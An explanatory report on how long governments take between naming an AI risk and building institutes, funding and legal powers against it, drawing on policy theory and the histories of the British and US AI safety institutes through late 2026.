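# The lag between governments naming an AI risk and building capacity against it

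## How the lag is defined and measured

The lag is the time between a government naming an AI risk and building the capacity to act on it, for example by hiring engineers or passing a law. A government can leave a risk unaddressed because it doesn't see the risk or because it lacks the means to act. Better information solves only the first problem, so a government that understands a risk well can still go years without hiring engineers or passing a law.

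According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research, while others may not yet appreciate how large the advances are. Britain's handling of "loss of control", the possibility that AI systems will escape human oversight, is an example of the first problem. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 noted that the current government and its predecessor had both acknowledged the risk, and that Britain had no law specific to AI.

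A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI safety institute is a public body whose technical staff test such models for dangerous abilities and study ways to make them safer. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

### Naming and capacity

A government names a risk when it first says, in a dated official document or statement, that the particular risk is real and is its concern. The UK Government's foreword to its 2023 National Risk Register says that technologies such as AI bring "opportunities, but also a number of risks", which does not count because it identifies no particular risk. A report from outside experts, even one that ministers commissioned, does not count until the government adopts its view.

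Some statements are borderline. According to the House of Lords Library, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan has said that many experts take loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". He was reporting other people's views in the first part and came close to accepting a duty in the second, though he did not say whose attention he meant.

Capacity means the staff, budget, testing ability and legal powers a government needs to act on the risk. Testing ability is the tools, computing power and access that let officials find out for themselves what a model can do, preferably before its developer releases it. Legal powers let a public body compel actions such as handing over a model or reporting an accident. Strength in one component does little to make up for weakness in another. An institute with excellent staff can test only the models that companies choose to share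 if it has no legal powers, and a regulator with strong powers but no testers has to rely on what companies say their models do.

Auditors already separate acknowledging a risk from having the means to deal with it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has kept a list of troubled government programmes since 1990 and publishes the year it added each one. GAO's *High Risk List* (2025) grades each area on five criteria, including leadership commitment and capacity, which it defines as the "people and resources" to resolve the risk. An agency can therefore score fully on commitment and not at all on capacity. GAO's definition is narrower than the four components above because its list covers programmes that already exist, whereas a government facing a new technology may also have to create the agency and its legal powers.

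### Five dates, three lags

Five dates describe each case: the day the government names the risk, the day it announces a body to deal with it, the day that body has the money and staff the government said it needed, the day the body starts work, and the day a public body can first compel someone to act on the risk. They need not fall in that order. A body can open with a dozen people and reach its full budget two years later, and a law can pass before the institute that will apply it exists.

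This report measures three lags, all starting when a government names the risk. The founding lag ends on the body's first day of operation, the funding lag when the body has money and staff on the stated scale, and the legal-powers lag when the first power of compulsion becomes usable. The announcement of the body ends none of them, but its date is worth recording because governments publicise it most, so people most easily mistake it for the opening date.

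The start of the lag is the hardest date to fix. Strategy papers tend to give the earliest date because they list many possible risks in a sentence each, often without making anyone responsible for them. Risk registers look more solid, but their entries may come late. Britain's register is the public version of an internal assessment, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), so officials may have recognised a risk well before it was published. The register also concentrates on acute risks, while the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term ones. When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister Dan Jarvis replied about AI in general, saying in February 2026 that the 2025 edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, according to the text in Parallel Parliament's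 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Speeches are easy to date, but they usually come after a government has already named the risk elsewhere. In November 2023 Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by the governments at its AI Safety Summit, which mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of autonomous systems that might evade human control. Using the MI5 speech as the date Britain named the risk would shorten every British lag by almost two years. Under the definition above, the declaration sets the date if a sentence in a joint declaration commits each signatory.

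End dates are easier to agree on, but only after settling what counts as an end. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on robots and other machines that run on AI, offers a useful rule that a lag ends only when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The rule still leaves a choice between the day an institute hires its first scientist, the day it first tests a model and the day it first publishes a result, which can be many months apart. The first test is the most defensible end date, because from then on the government has information that it did not have to get from a company.

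The funding date has a weakness because it depends on a figure that the government chose. A government that asks for little reaches its target quickly, and one that never states a figure has no measurable funding lag. A law has one date when parliament passes it, another when it enters into force, and sometimes later dates when its duties begin. Liu notes that the EU's AI Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but that its main requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The relevant date is when an official could first use the power against the risk in question.

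### An invented example

An invented country, Arlund, faces the risk that AI models will help criminals break into computer networks. On 1 March 2019 its science ministry published an AI strategy that mentioned, in one sentence, that AI might one day make such attacks cheaper. On 1 September 2020 the government put the risk in its national register, with an estimated likelihood and a responsible ministry. On 1 March 2022 the prime minister gave a speech about the danger and promised an institute with 100 staff and 50 million crowns a year. A press release followed on 1 June 2022. The institute tested its first model on 1 March 2023, when it had 20 staff, and reached the promised staff and budget on 1 September 2024. On 1 March 2026 a law came into force that lets the institute demand access to any model on sale in Arlund.

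The strategy's "might one day" stops short of calling the risk real, and no ministry took charge of it. The register entry meets both conditions, so Arlund named the risk on 1 September 2020. Its founding lag is 30 months, its funding lag 48 and its legal-powers lag 66. The other two starting dates give very different answers:

| Starting date | Founding lag | Funding lag | Legal-powers lag |
|---|---|---|---|
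| Strategy paper, 1 March 2019 | 48 months | 66 months | 84 months |
| Risk register, 1 September 2020 | 30 months | 48 months | 66 months |
| Prime minister's speech, 1 March 2022 | 12 months | 30 months | 48 months |

Arlund's founding lag is four times as long when measured from the strategy paper as when measured from the speech, and its legal-powers lag is three quarters longer. Moving the start adds the same number of months to every lag, so the shortest lag changes most in proportion. The differences between the lags stay the same, so on any row Arlund took 18 months to get from a working institute to a fully funded one, and 18 more to give it a legal power.

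This makes comparisons within a country more reliable than comparisons between countries. Suppose a neighbour opened its institute 24 months after its prime minister's speech. Arlund took half as long if both lags are measured from the speeches, but longer than its neighbour if Arlund's lag is measured from its register. Any ranking of governments has to start from the same kind of document in each country, and even then one country may put in a register what another puts in an annual report.

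Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they measure delays such as the time from infection to symptoms, because they often know each date only to within a range. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against simply taking the midpoint of the range, which can bias the estimate. For Arlund, it is sensible to state 30 months, explain why, and print 12 and 48 beside it.

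### Lags that are still running

Many of the most important lags are still open, meaning that the capacity does not yet exist and only the lag's minimum length is known. Britain's legal-powers lag on loss of control, counted from the Bletchley Declaration, had run for about 26 months when the House of Lords Library reported that there was no AI-specific law. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, was still asking the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient, in a letter on the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

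Leaving out governments that have not yet built capacity, because their lag has no final figure, makes the average lag look too short, since the slowest governments are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose that three countries named the same risk on 1 September 2020. One had a legal power after 30 months, Arlund had one after 66, and a third, Besk, still had none on 1 December 2026, after 75 months. The average of the two finished cases is 48 months. Counting Besk at 75 months raises the average to 57, which is still too low because Besk's lag is still growing. The median is a better measure here because it stays at 66 months however long Besk takes, as Besk is already the slowest of the three.

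Medical statisticians treat this as a common error. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial on patient records, warns that times look shorter than they are if unfinished cases are either dropped or treated as finished. It recommends the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each patient for as long as they were under observation. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate from early 2020 that put the average incubation period of COVID-19 at 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 after, enough to change the advisable quarantine from 10 days to 14. They add that in a fast-growing epidemic, where most cases are recent, the uncorrected average can be too low by as much as half. Most AI risks are also recent cases, since governments named them only in the last few years. With only three jurisdictions to compare, an estimator would be of little use, and it is simpler to write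 "at least 26 months" and keep the case in the table.

### Recognition, decision and implementation

Economists divided policy delays into stages long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Friedman (1948) argued that governments should not try to steer the economy through discretionary policy, partly because any corrective action goes through three delays: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Textbooks have since subdivided the middle delay. OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* describes a recognition lag while officials work out that a recession has begun, a legislative lag while a bill passes, and an implementation lag until the projects start. A Macmillan textbook calls the legislative lag the decision lag and extends the implementation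 lag until the policy affects the economy.

The lag between naming a risk and building capacity against it is the middle of Friedman's three delays. In OpenStax's terms, it combines the legislative and implementation lags and ends when the new body or power is usable. It doesn't count the time a government took to notice the risk, or measure whether the new institute makes anyone safer. A government that ignores a danger for ten years, then names it and builds an institute within six months, therefore has a short lag.

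Friedman also saw that the middle delay depends on the kind of action. A central bank can buy or sell securities almost at once. A tax change takes longer, because officials must print forms and taxpayers must adjust. Government spending on goods and services, which includes building a testing laboratory, is usually slowest, because even well-planned projects take time to get going efficiently.

Friedman's first delay can be negative if forecasters see a disturbance coming and officials act before it arrives. This matters more for AI than it did for recessions, because governments have named some AI risks before any serious harm occurred. A long lag may then do no damage if the capacity is ready before the harm. The lag in months measures how long a government took, so any damage done in the meantime needs separate evidence.

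### The pacing problem

Writers on technology law use a related term, the pacing problem, for the tendency of technology to change faster than law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the term to work by Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses. Bengio and colleagues describe the current version of the problem, in which the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

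The lag between naming a risk and building capacity begins only when a government has said that the risk is real and is its concern. It differs from the pacing problem, which begins when the technology changes, whether or not any official has noticed. A country whose ministers have never mentioned AI-assisted cyberattacks may have a severe pacing problem but no lag. A government could also have a long lag with little or no pacing problem, if it named a risk from a technology that had barely changed in decades and then took ten years to hire an inspector.

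Experts disagree about how general the pacing problem is. *Governing rapid technological change (2025)*, a survey of specialists on European AI governance, found that most expected AI to outpace governments' regulatory capacity within a decade. One respondent objected that the old claim that law trails innovation is "not universally true", and pointed to the EU's data protection law and its AI Act, neither of which ties its rules to a particular technology.

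Even so, a fast-changing technology can lengthen a lag by changing what counts as enough capacity. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that decide which models need extra precautions by the computing power used to train them. Developers can now improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power while it is answering, which a training threshold does not capture. A government that spent three years preparing to enforce such a threshold might have the staff, budget and law in place on schedule, and find that some of the models it was worried about fall below the threshold.

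## Theories of why acknowledged risks wait, and the case for waiting

A government that has named a risk already accepts that it exists, so disbelief doesn't explain a long lag in building capacity against it. Political scientists have proposed other explanations, including the rarity of good opportunities to act and the number of people who must approve a plan. Some lawyers and economists argue that governments are often right to wait. Most of this work is about other policy areas, such as public works and oil spills, so applying it to AI is an inference.

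### Attention and timing

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up some problems and neglect others. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government between 1976 and 1979. He concluded that three "streams" run through government more or less independently. The problem stream contains conditions that officials regard as problems. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years. The politics stream contains elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised interests. Big changes tend to happen when all three meet, in a brief period Kingdon called a policy window.

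DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the framework applies when people can see the same problem in more than one way. AI is a clear case, since one ministry may see a new model as an industrial opportunity and another as a security threat. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most policy windows close before anyone can use them. Attention often moves to another problem before officials have considered their options, so someone may need to prepare a solution in advance. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) lists this as a habit of people who get their proposals adopted.

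Naming a risk affects only the problem stream. If Kingdon is right, the lag should last only months where a costed proposal was ready when ministers became interested. Where none was ready, the government has to wait for another window, which may take years however serious the risk is. The theory is hard to test because analysts can simply assume a window was open whenever a law passed and closed whenever one failed. A fair test needs signs of a window that don't depend on the result, such as a new minister or a jump in parliamentary questions.

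Kingdon's windows explain change better than they explain stability, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts this among the framework's limitations. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that a small group of agencies, legislators and interest groups often controls an issue and promotes a favourable picture of it. Under this arrangement, which they called a policy monopoly, policy changes only a little each year. Critics can break the monopoly by changing how people see the issue, or by taking it to a court, committee or level of government that the group doesn't control, and policy may then change drastically within a few years. One of their cases was American civilian nuclear power. A close circle around the Atomic Energy Commission controlled it for years and promoted it as a symbol of progress,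 but lost control once opponents persuaded the public, the courts and the states to look at its dangers.

In later work on US federal budgets, they and their colleagues found that most programmes change very little from one year to the next while a few change enormously. Applied to AI risks, this suggests that few lags would be of middling length, because governments would build capacity either in a rush or hardly at all. An institute's budget would jump rather than climb steadily. A ministry whose job is to promote the AI industry could act as a policy monopoly from the start, even when a risk is so new that no group has had time to form one.

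### Waiting for harm

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which can set off a burst of change. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events, concentrated in a particular place or group, that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the US Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, after Congress had argued over such legislation for more than a decade. Focusing events in computer security and biosecurity include the Morris worm of 1988 and the anthrax letters of 2001.

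Birkland found that disasters don't always have this effect. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, which he attributed to scientists and engineers who had already organised to press for it. The effect can also wear off. People rush to buy earthquake insurance after a quake, but sales fall as memories fade. A frightened government may also respond badly. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that agencies which ignore probabilities may overlook real risks or spend heavily for little gain. A focusing event could therefore shorten the lag and still leave a government with the wrong capacity.

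If Birkland is right, capacity should arrive soon after a visible harm, and the lag would depend mostly on how long it takes for something to go wrong. Some AI risks fit the theory badly. A gradual loss of human control over AI systems would have no single date or place, so it might not produce a focusing event until very late.

*Predictable Surprises* (2004), by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, describes events that catch organisations unawares even though their leaders already had the information to foresee them. One of its main examples is the weakness of American airport security before September 2001. Leaders in such cases know that a problem is getting worse, but fixing it means accepting a definite loss now to avoid an uncertain one later. A small, vocal minority may also gain from leaving things as they are. This implies that naming a risk achieves little by itself, and that the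 lag should be longest for legal powers, because a power to compel companies puts burdens on people who can lobby against it, while many companies may tolerate a voluntary testing institute.

Disasters are hard to learn from because earlier warnings look much clearer afterwards than they did at the time. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto tried to allow for this in *Warning about War* (2019), their study of warnings about violent conflict. They treated a warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on the person giving it, the message and the recipient. An official may notice a warning and believe it, yet put other matters first or see nothing useful to do. When a government names an AI risk, that is evidence that it believes the risk is real, but not that it considers the risk a priority. The lag should be shorter where the warning came with a realistic request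 from someone ministers already trusted, such as an intelligence chief or a scientific adviser.

### Seventy approvals

Even a government that wants to act can take years. The best-known study of this, *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973), describes an attempt by the US Economic Development Administration to create jobs for unemployed Black residents of Oakland, California, by paying for public works. Nangpuhan's (2011) university class notes on the book list an airport hangar, a marine terminal, an industrial park and an access road, totalling about $23.3 million. The money was available, local people seemed to favour the plan and there was little conflict. Yet *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that almost nothing had happened after several years. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Participants had to keep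 to their agreements, and many different people had to give approvals.

They counted 70 approvals. If each has the same chance *p* of success, and each outcome is independent of the others, the chance that all 70 succeed is *p* multiplied by itself 70 times, or *p*⁷⁰. Several of the figures they printed don't match this formula:

| Chance of each approval | Chance that all 70 succeed, as printed | Recalculated | Approvals that bring the chance below half, as printed | Recalculated |
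|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.000000125 | 0.000000165 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.000644 | 0.000627 | 7 | 7 |
| 95% | 0.00395 | 0.0276 | 14 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.489 | 0.495 | 68 | 69 |

The only large error is in the 95% row, where the true chance is about seven times the printed one but still under 3%, so the argument holds. Even when every participant is 99% likely to agree, the whole plan has slightly less than a 50% chance of success.

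The model's assumptions are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. Real approvals aren't independent, since an official is more likely to agree once colleagues have. Officials can also bargain, ask again or find a way round a refusal. If each of the 70 approvals has a 95% chance and a refused applicant can try once more at the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole plan's chance of success rises from under 3% to 84%. Combining the 70 approvals into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, gives the plan a 60% chance without second attempts.

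Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, examined similar tactics in ten pieces of environmental legislation. Sponsors could attach a proposal to another bill, or phase it in to spread the costs and benefits. Phasing in may help a law pass while delaying when officials can use it, which complicates its effect on the legal-powers lag.

If officials can try again after a refusal, the refusal delays the plan without ending it, which makes the model more useful for studying delay. If each attempt takes a week, 70 approvals in sequence take about 16 months when each attempt has a 99% chance of success, and about 20 months at 80%. Running them seven at a time at 99% would take only about 11 weeks. The number of approvals needed in sequence therefore matters much more than the reluctance of the people giving them. The exception is a refusal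 that nobody can quickly reverse, such as a parliament's rejection of a bill, which is another reason to expect legal powers to arrive later than staff.

In Nangpuhan's summary, Pressman and Wildavsky expected participants who favoured a project to cause little delay and those who strongly opposed it to cause the most, because opponents bargain over essentials. Nangpuhan also notes that the agency's separate task force for Oakland created a further problem, since a new organisation has to write its own guidelines and hire its own people. Governments that set up new AI institutes have to do the same.

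The approvals argument covers only part of the lag. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), Van Meter and Van Horn say implementation begins after legislation has passed and the government has committed funds. Years may pass between naming a risk and that point, and Kingdon's windows or Birkland's disasters may explain that delay better. Oakland may also be an unusually bad case. In *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation* (1986), Sabatier observed that most early American studies examined a single case and reached very pessimistic conclusions, while later researchers compared cases and tried to explain why some went better than others.

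### The case for waiting

All these theories treat delay as a failure, but a government may also wait because it doesn't yet know enough. *The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) argues that early in a technology's life, a government could control it fairly easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology and "control has become costly and slow". This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, gives governments reason both to wait and to act early. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and keeping technologies flexible enough for governments to change course.

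Economists have a more exact version of the argument for keeping options open. Suppose that Arlund, the invented country with an AI-assisted hacking problem, can pass a law that costs 100 million crowns and that it can't undo. The law prevents 240 million crowns of damage if the risk is serious, which has an even chance of being true, and none otherwise. Passing it now is worth 20 million on average. If Arlund waits a year and learns whether the risk is serious, it can pass the law only if it needs it. Even if a serious risk does 40 million crowns of damage during that year, waiting is worth 50 million on average. Waiting is the better choice as long as a year's damage from a serious risk is less than 100 million.

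If Arlund knows no more after waiting a year, the wait had no value and it should have passed the law at the start. The same argument favors early protection when the harm, rather than the law, can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) to justify caution about building on natural land, because a country can develop a valley later but can't easily restore it. People who fear a permanent loss of control over AI can make the same case for early restrictions.

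Dickinson (2026), a lawyer who favours waiting, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies tend to produce wonder, then fear, then legislation. After the printing press spread the ideas of the Reformation, the Catholic Church required approval for new books and published a list of forbidden ones, and the English Crown licensed printers. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book blaming comics for juvenile delinquency. The US Senate held hearings that year, and by October the industry, under threat of regulation, had adopted a strict code that constrained American comics for decades.

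Dickinson adds that legislators can't gather the detailed, fast-changing information they would need to write good rules for AI, that large companies influence the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies find old rules hard to update. Rules can also hurt smaller competitors. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson prefers general law, such as the law of fraud, contract and compensation for harm, which judges can extend case by case, and thinks new law should be "rare, modest, and general". On this view, a long lag between naming a risk and gaining legal powers against it would often be a good sign.

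The history is limited evidence because most of Dickinson's detailed examples are about media, where the fear was largely about ideas and morals, rather than aircraft or medicines, whose dangers were physical. General law also works best after an injury, when there is someone to sue and something to compensate, and it offers less protection against very large or permanent harm. Dickinson accepts that new statutes are sometimes sensible.

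### Building capacity without making rules

Much of the case for waiting applies to making rules, not to hiring the people who would inform them. A government can hire engineers and test models without telling companies what to do, and can close the team if the danger fades. This eases the Collingridge dilemma, because officials learn about a technology while it is still fairly easy to control. The team's findings can also become the prepared solution that Kingdon thought a policy window required. In Arlund's case, a team that could settle within a year whether the risk was serious would be worth up to 30 million crowns, the amount by which waiting to learn is better than passing the law at once.

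That figure falls quickly if the team is less capable. A team with only an even chance of settling the question is worth 5 million, which may not cover the cost of its salaries and computing power. Real teams rarely answer such questions with certainty, and a small country may do more good by spending the money on inspectors for harms it already understands.

A testing team may also take on work that nobody planned for it. Managers have an incentive to find new tasks when the original one shrinks, and ministers may want the institute to help the industry as well as examine it. As Dickinson points out, agencies that avoid formal rulemaking tend to rely on guidance and informal enforcement, so a voluntary test could gradually become a requirement that no parliament had voted for.

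Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is the hardest problem to avoid. Dickinson cites the argument that agencies turn to industry experts because they lack expertise, legal authority and resources. Hiring testers helps with the expertise, but many of the best candidates come from AI companies or may want to work for them later. An institute without legal powers also depends on those companies for access. Having an institute may even prolong the wait for legal powers if ministers cite it as proof that they have dealt with the risk.

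### What to look for in the evidence

The theories disagree about which governments should be quick and what should come first:

- If Kingdon is right, the quick governments had a detailed proposal before ministers took an interest, and the severity of the risk made less difference.
- Baumgartner and Jones's theory implies very short and very long lags, with few in between, and budgets that change in jumps.
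- Birkland's work suggests that capacity follows soon after a visible harm, mainly where specialists had already organised. An institute that opened before any such harm would count against this as a general explanation.
- Bazerman and Watkins would expect little capacity before a disaster, and powers that impose costs on companies to come last.
- For Meyer, De Franco and Otto, a specific request from a trusted adviser should shorten the lag even without a disaster.
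- Pressman and Wildavsky's argument implies that the lag grows with the number of approvals that must happen in sequence. A team inside an existing department should therefore open sooner than a new agency.
- If the case for waiting is right, governments that legislated early should have had to postpone or rewrite their rules, and those that waited should have suffered no more harm.

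## When governments named AI risks and when they founded institutes

Britain, the United States and the European Union all opened public bodies for advanced AI between November 2023 and February 2024. Their first official papers on AI risks appeared between 2016 and 2021. The lag between paper and public body therefore ranges from one day to more than seven years, depending mostly on which paper one counts from.

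### Britain

The British government published its National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021. Most of it was about investment, skills and getting businesses to use AI. But in a passage on long-term safety, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system that roughly matches people at most tasks but pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They also promised to look for emerging AI safety problems and to work with national security officials and researchers on catastrophic risks.

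That passage names a risk. Like the mention in the strategy of the invented country Arlund, it is brief and appears in a paper about something else, but ministers treated the danger as real and gave officials something to do about it. It came 25 months before the Bletchley Declaration, so measuring Britain's lag on loss of control from the declaration gives only a minimum.

For the next 19 months the government set up no dedicated body. A March 2023 white paper left AI mainly to existing regulators. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. At first the taskforce's job was as much to help Britain build and adopt these models as to make them safe. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it, and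 by September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring safety researchers. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley Declaration, and the taskforce became its core.

The founding lag from the strategy to the institute is therefore 25 months, or 21 if the taskforce counts as the public body and the appointment of its chair as its first day. Either way, nobody was building anything for most of that time, and the building itself took about six months.

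*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace surprising "even to them". The meeting took place in May, a month after ministers had announced the taskforce, so it can't explain why Britain started building capacity, though it may explain why a taskforce with a mixed brief became a safety institute. No AI disaster came before either step, which counts against Birkland's focusing events as an explanation and fits the idea that ministers respond to warnings from people they already listen to. However, Sunak was describing the meeting three years later, and the company heads had commercial reasons to call their products powerful.

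The 2023 National Risk Register, published that August, is a poor starting point for measuring the lag. It briefly covered AI as a chronic risk, with misinformation as one example, and the taskforce already existed by then. Counting from the register gives a three-month lag before the institute was founded, but for a risk that wasn't the institute's main concern.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations of frontier models to November 2023, the month the institute opened. Testing this early is unusual, and was probably possible because the taskforce had been hiring over the summer.

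On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The body kept its staff and its place in the science ministry, so the renaming doesn't change the founding date, but it does narrow the risks that date applies to. Britain has had an institute responsible for AI-assisted cyberattacks since 2023, but has relied on its ordinary regulators to deal with discrimination by algorithms.

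AISI's leadership has also changed. In May 2026, The New York Times described Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time role at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, Henry de Zoete was director. The institute kept testing models and publishing research throughout.

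### The United States

On 12 October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council advised agencies to plan for AI's effect on cybersecurity and wanted AI specialists and safety engineers to develop a field of AI safety engineering. It also concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

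The US lag on AI-related cybersecurity could be measured from the 2016 report, but the lag on loss of control could not, because officials considered that risk and decided it was not yet their concern.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report on 1 March 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The commissioners wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to develop standards and tools for judging whether AI models are reliable. Because the commissioners were outside experts, their warning would count as the government naming these risks only once an administration adopted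 it.

President Biden named several AI risks in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (cited in White House, 2024). The order gave companies and agencies duties concerning a class of very capable models, defined partly by the risk that they might make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight".

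The date could be set earlier, at July 2023. That month, seven AI companies promised, at the White House's request, to have their models tested for biological and cyber dangers before release, so officials must already have considered those dangers real. But the companies made those promises, and the executive order is the first document in which the government took on duties of its own.

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after the order. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST and named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director on 7 February 2024. That August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements left out other frontier companies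 and required no public account of the tests. The institute published its first evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jointly with the British institute on 19 November 2024.

Two governments announced institutes within a day of each other. Britain's was testing models that month, while the other took about a year to publish a result. Some of that gap comes from comparing the start of testing with a publication date. Most of the rest probably exists because Britain's taskforce had spent the summer of 2023 recruiting.

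President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open as part of NIST but lost the order that had set much of its work, and Kelly left the following month. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and gave CAISI the job of evaluating them.

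For about six months, the United States had an institute but no presidential policy in force that explained why it needed one. The new administration, which had inherited the institute, then named much the same national security risks again, with less emphasis on loss of control.

### The second renaming and the White House

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST changed its AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence*, the next day. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This report does not count the order as naming a risk, because it renames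 a technology without acknowledging any danger from it.

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The first was out in April, within days of being hired, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November. By then it had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

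Meanwhile, control over the centre was moving towards the White House. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, which would be around the time of the first director's dismissal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

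Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could soften or suppress test results that embarrass the industry. Its defenders think a small office close to the president might gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because an agency that reports to the White House can get a president's attention faster but has less protection if he dislikes its findings. The halt in publication makes the critics' worry harder to dismiss, although it began before the reported move and nobody has publicly shown that the White House caused it.

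Agencies other than CAISSI also have a role in frontier AI. Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models. Stanciuc describes the order's review of new models as voluntary for developers.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026),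 in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that the leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and that the Force had no budget or statutory authority.

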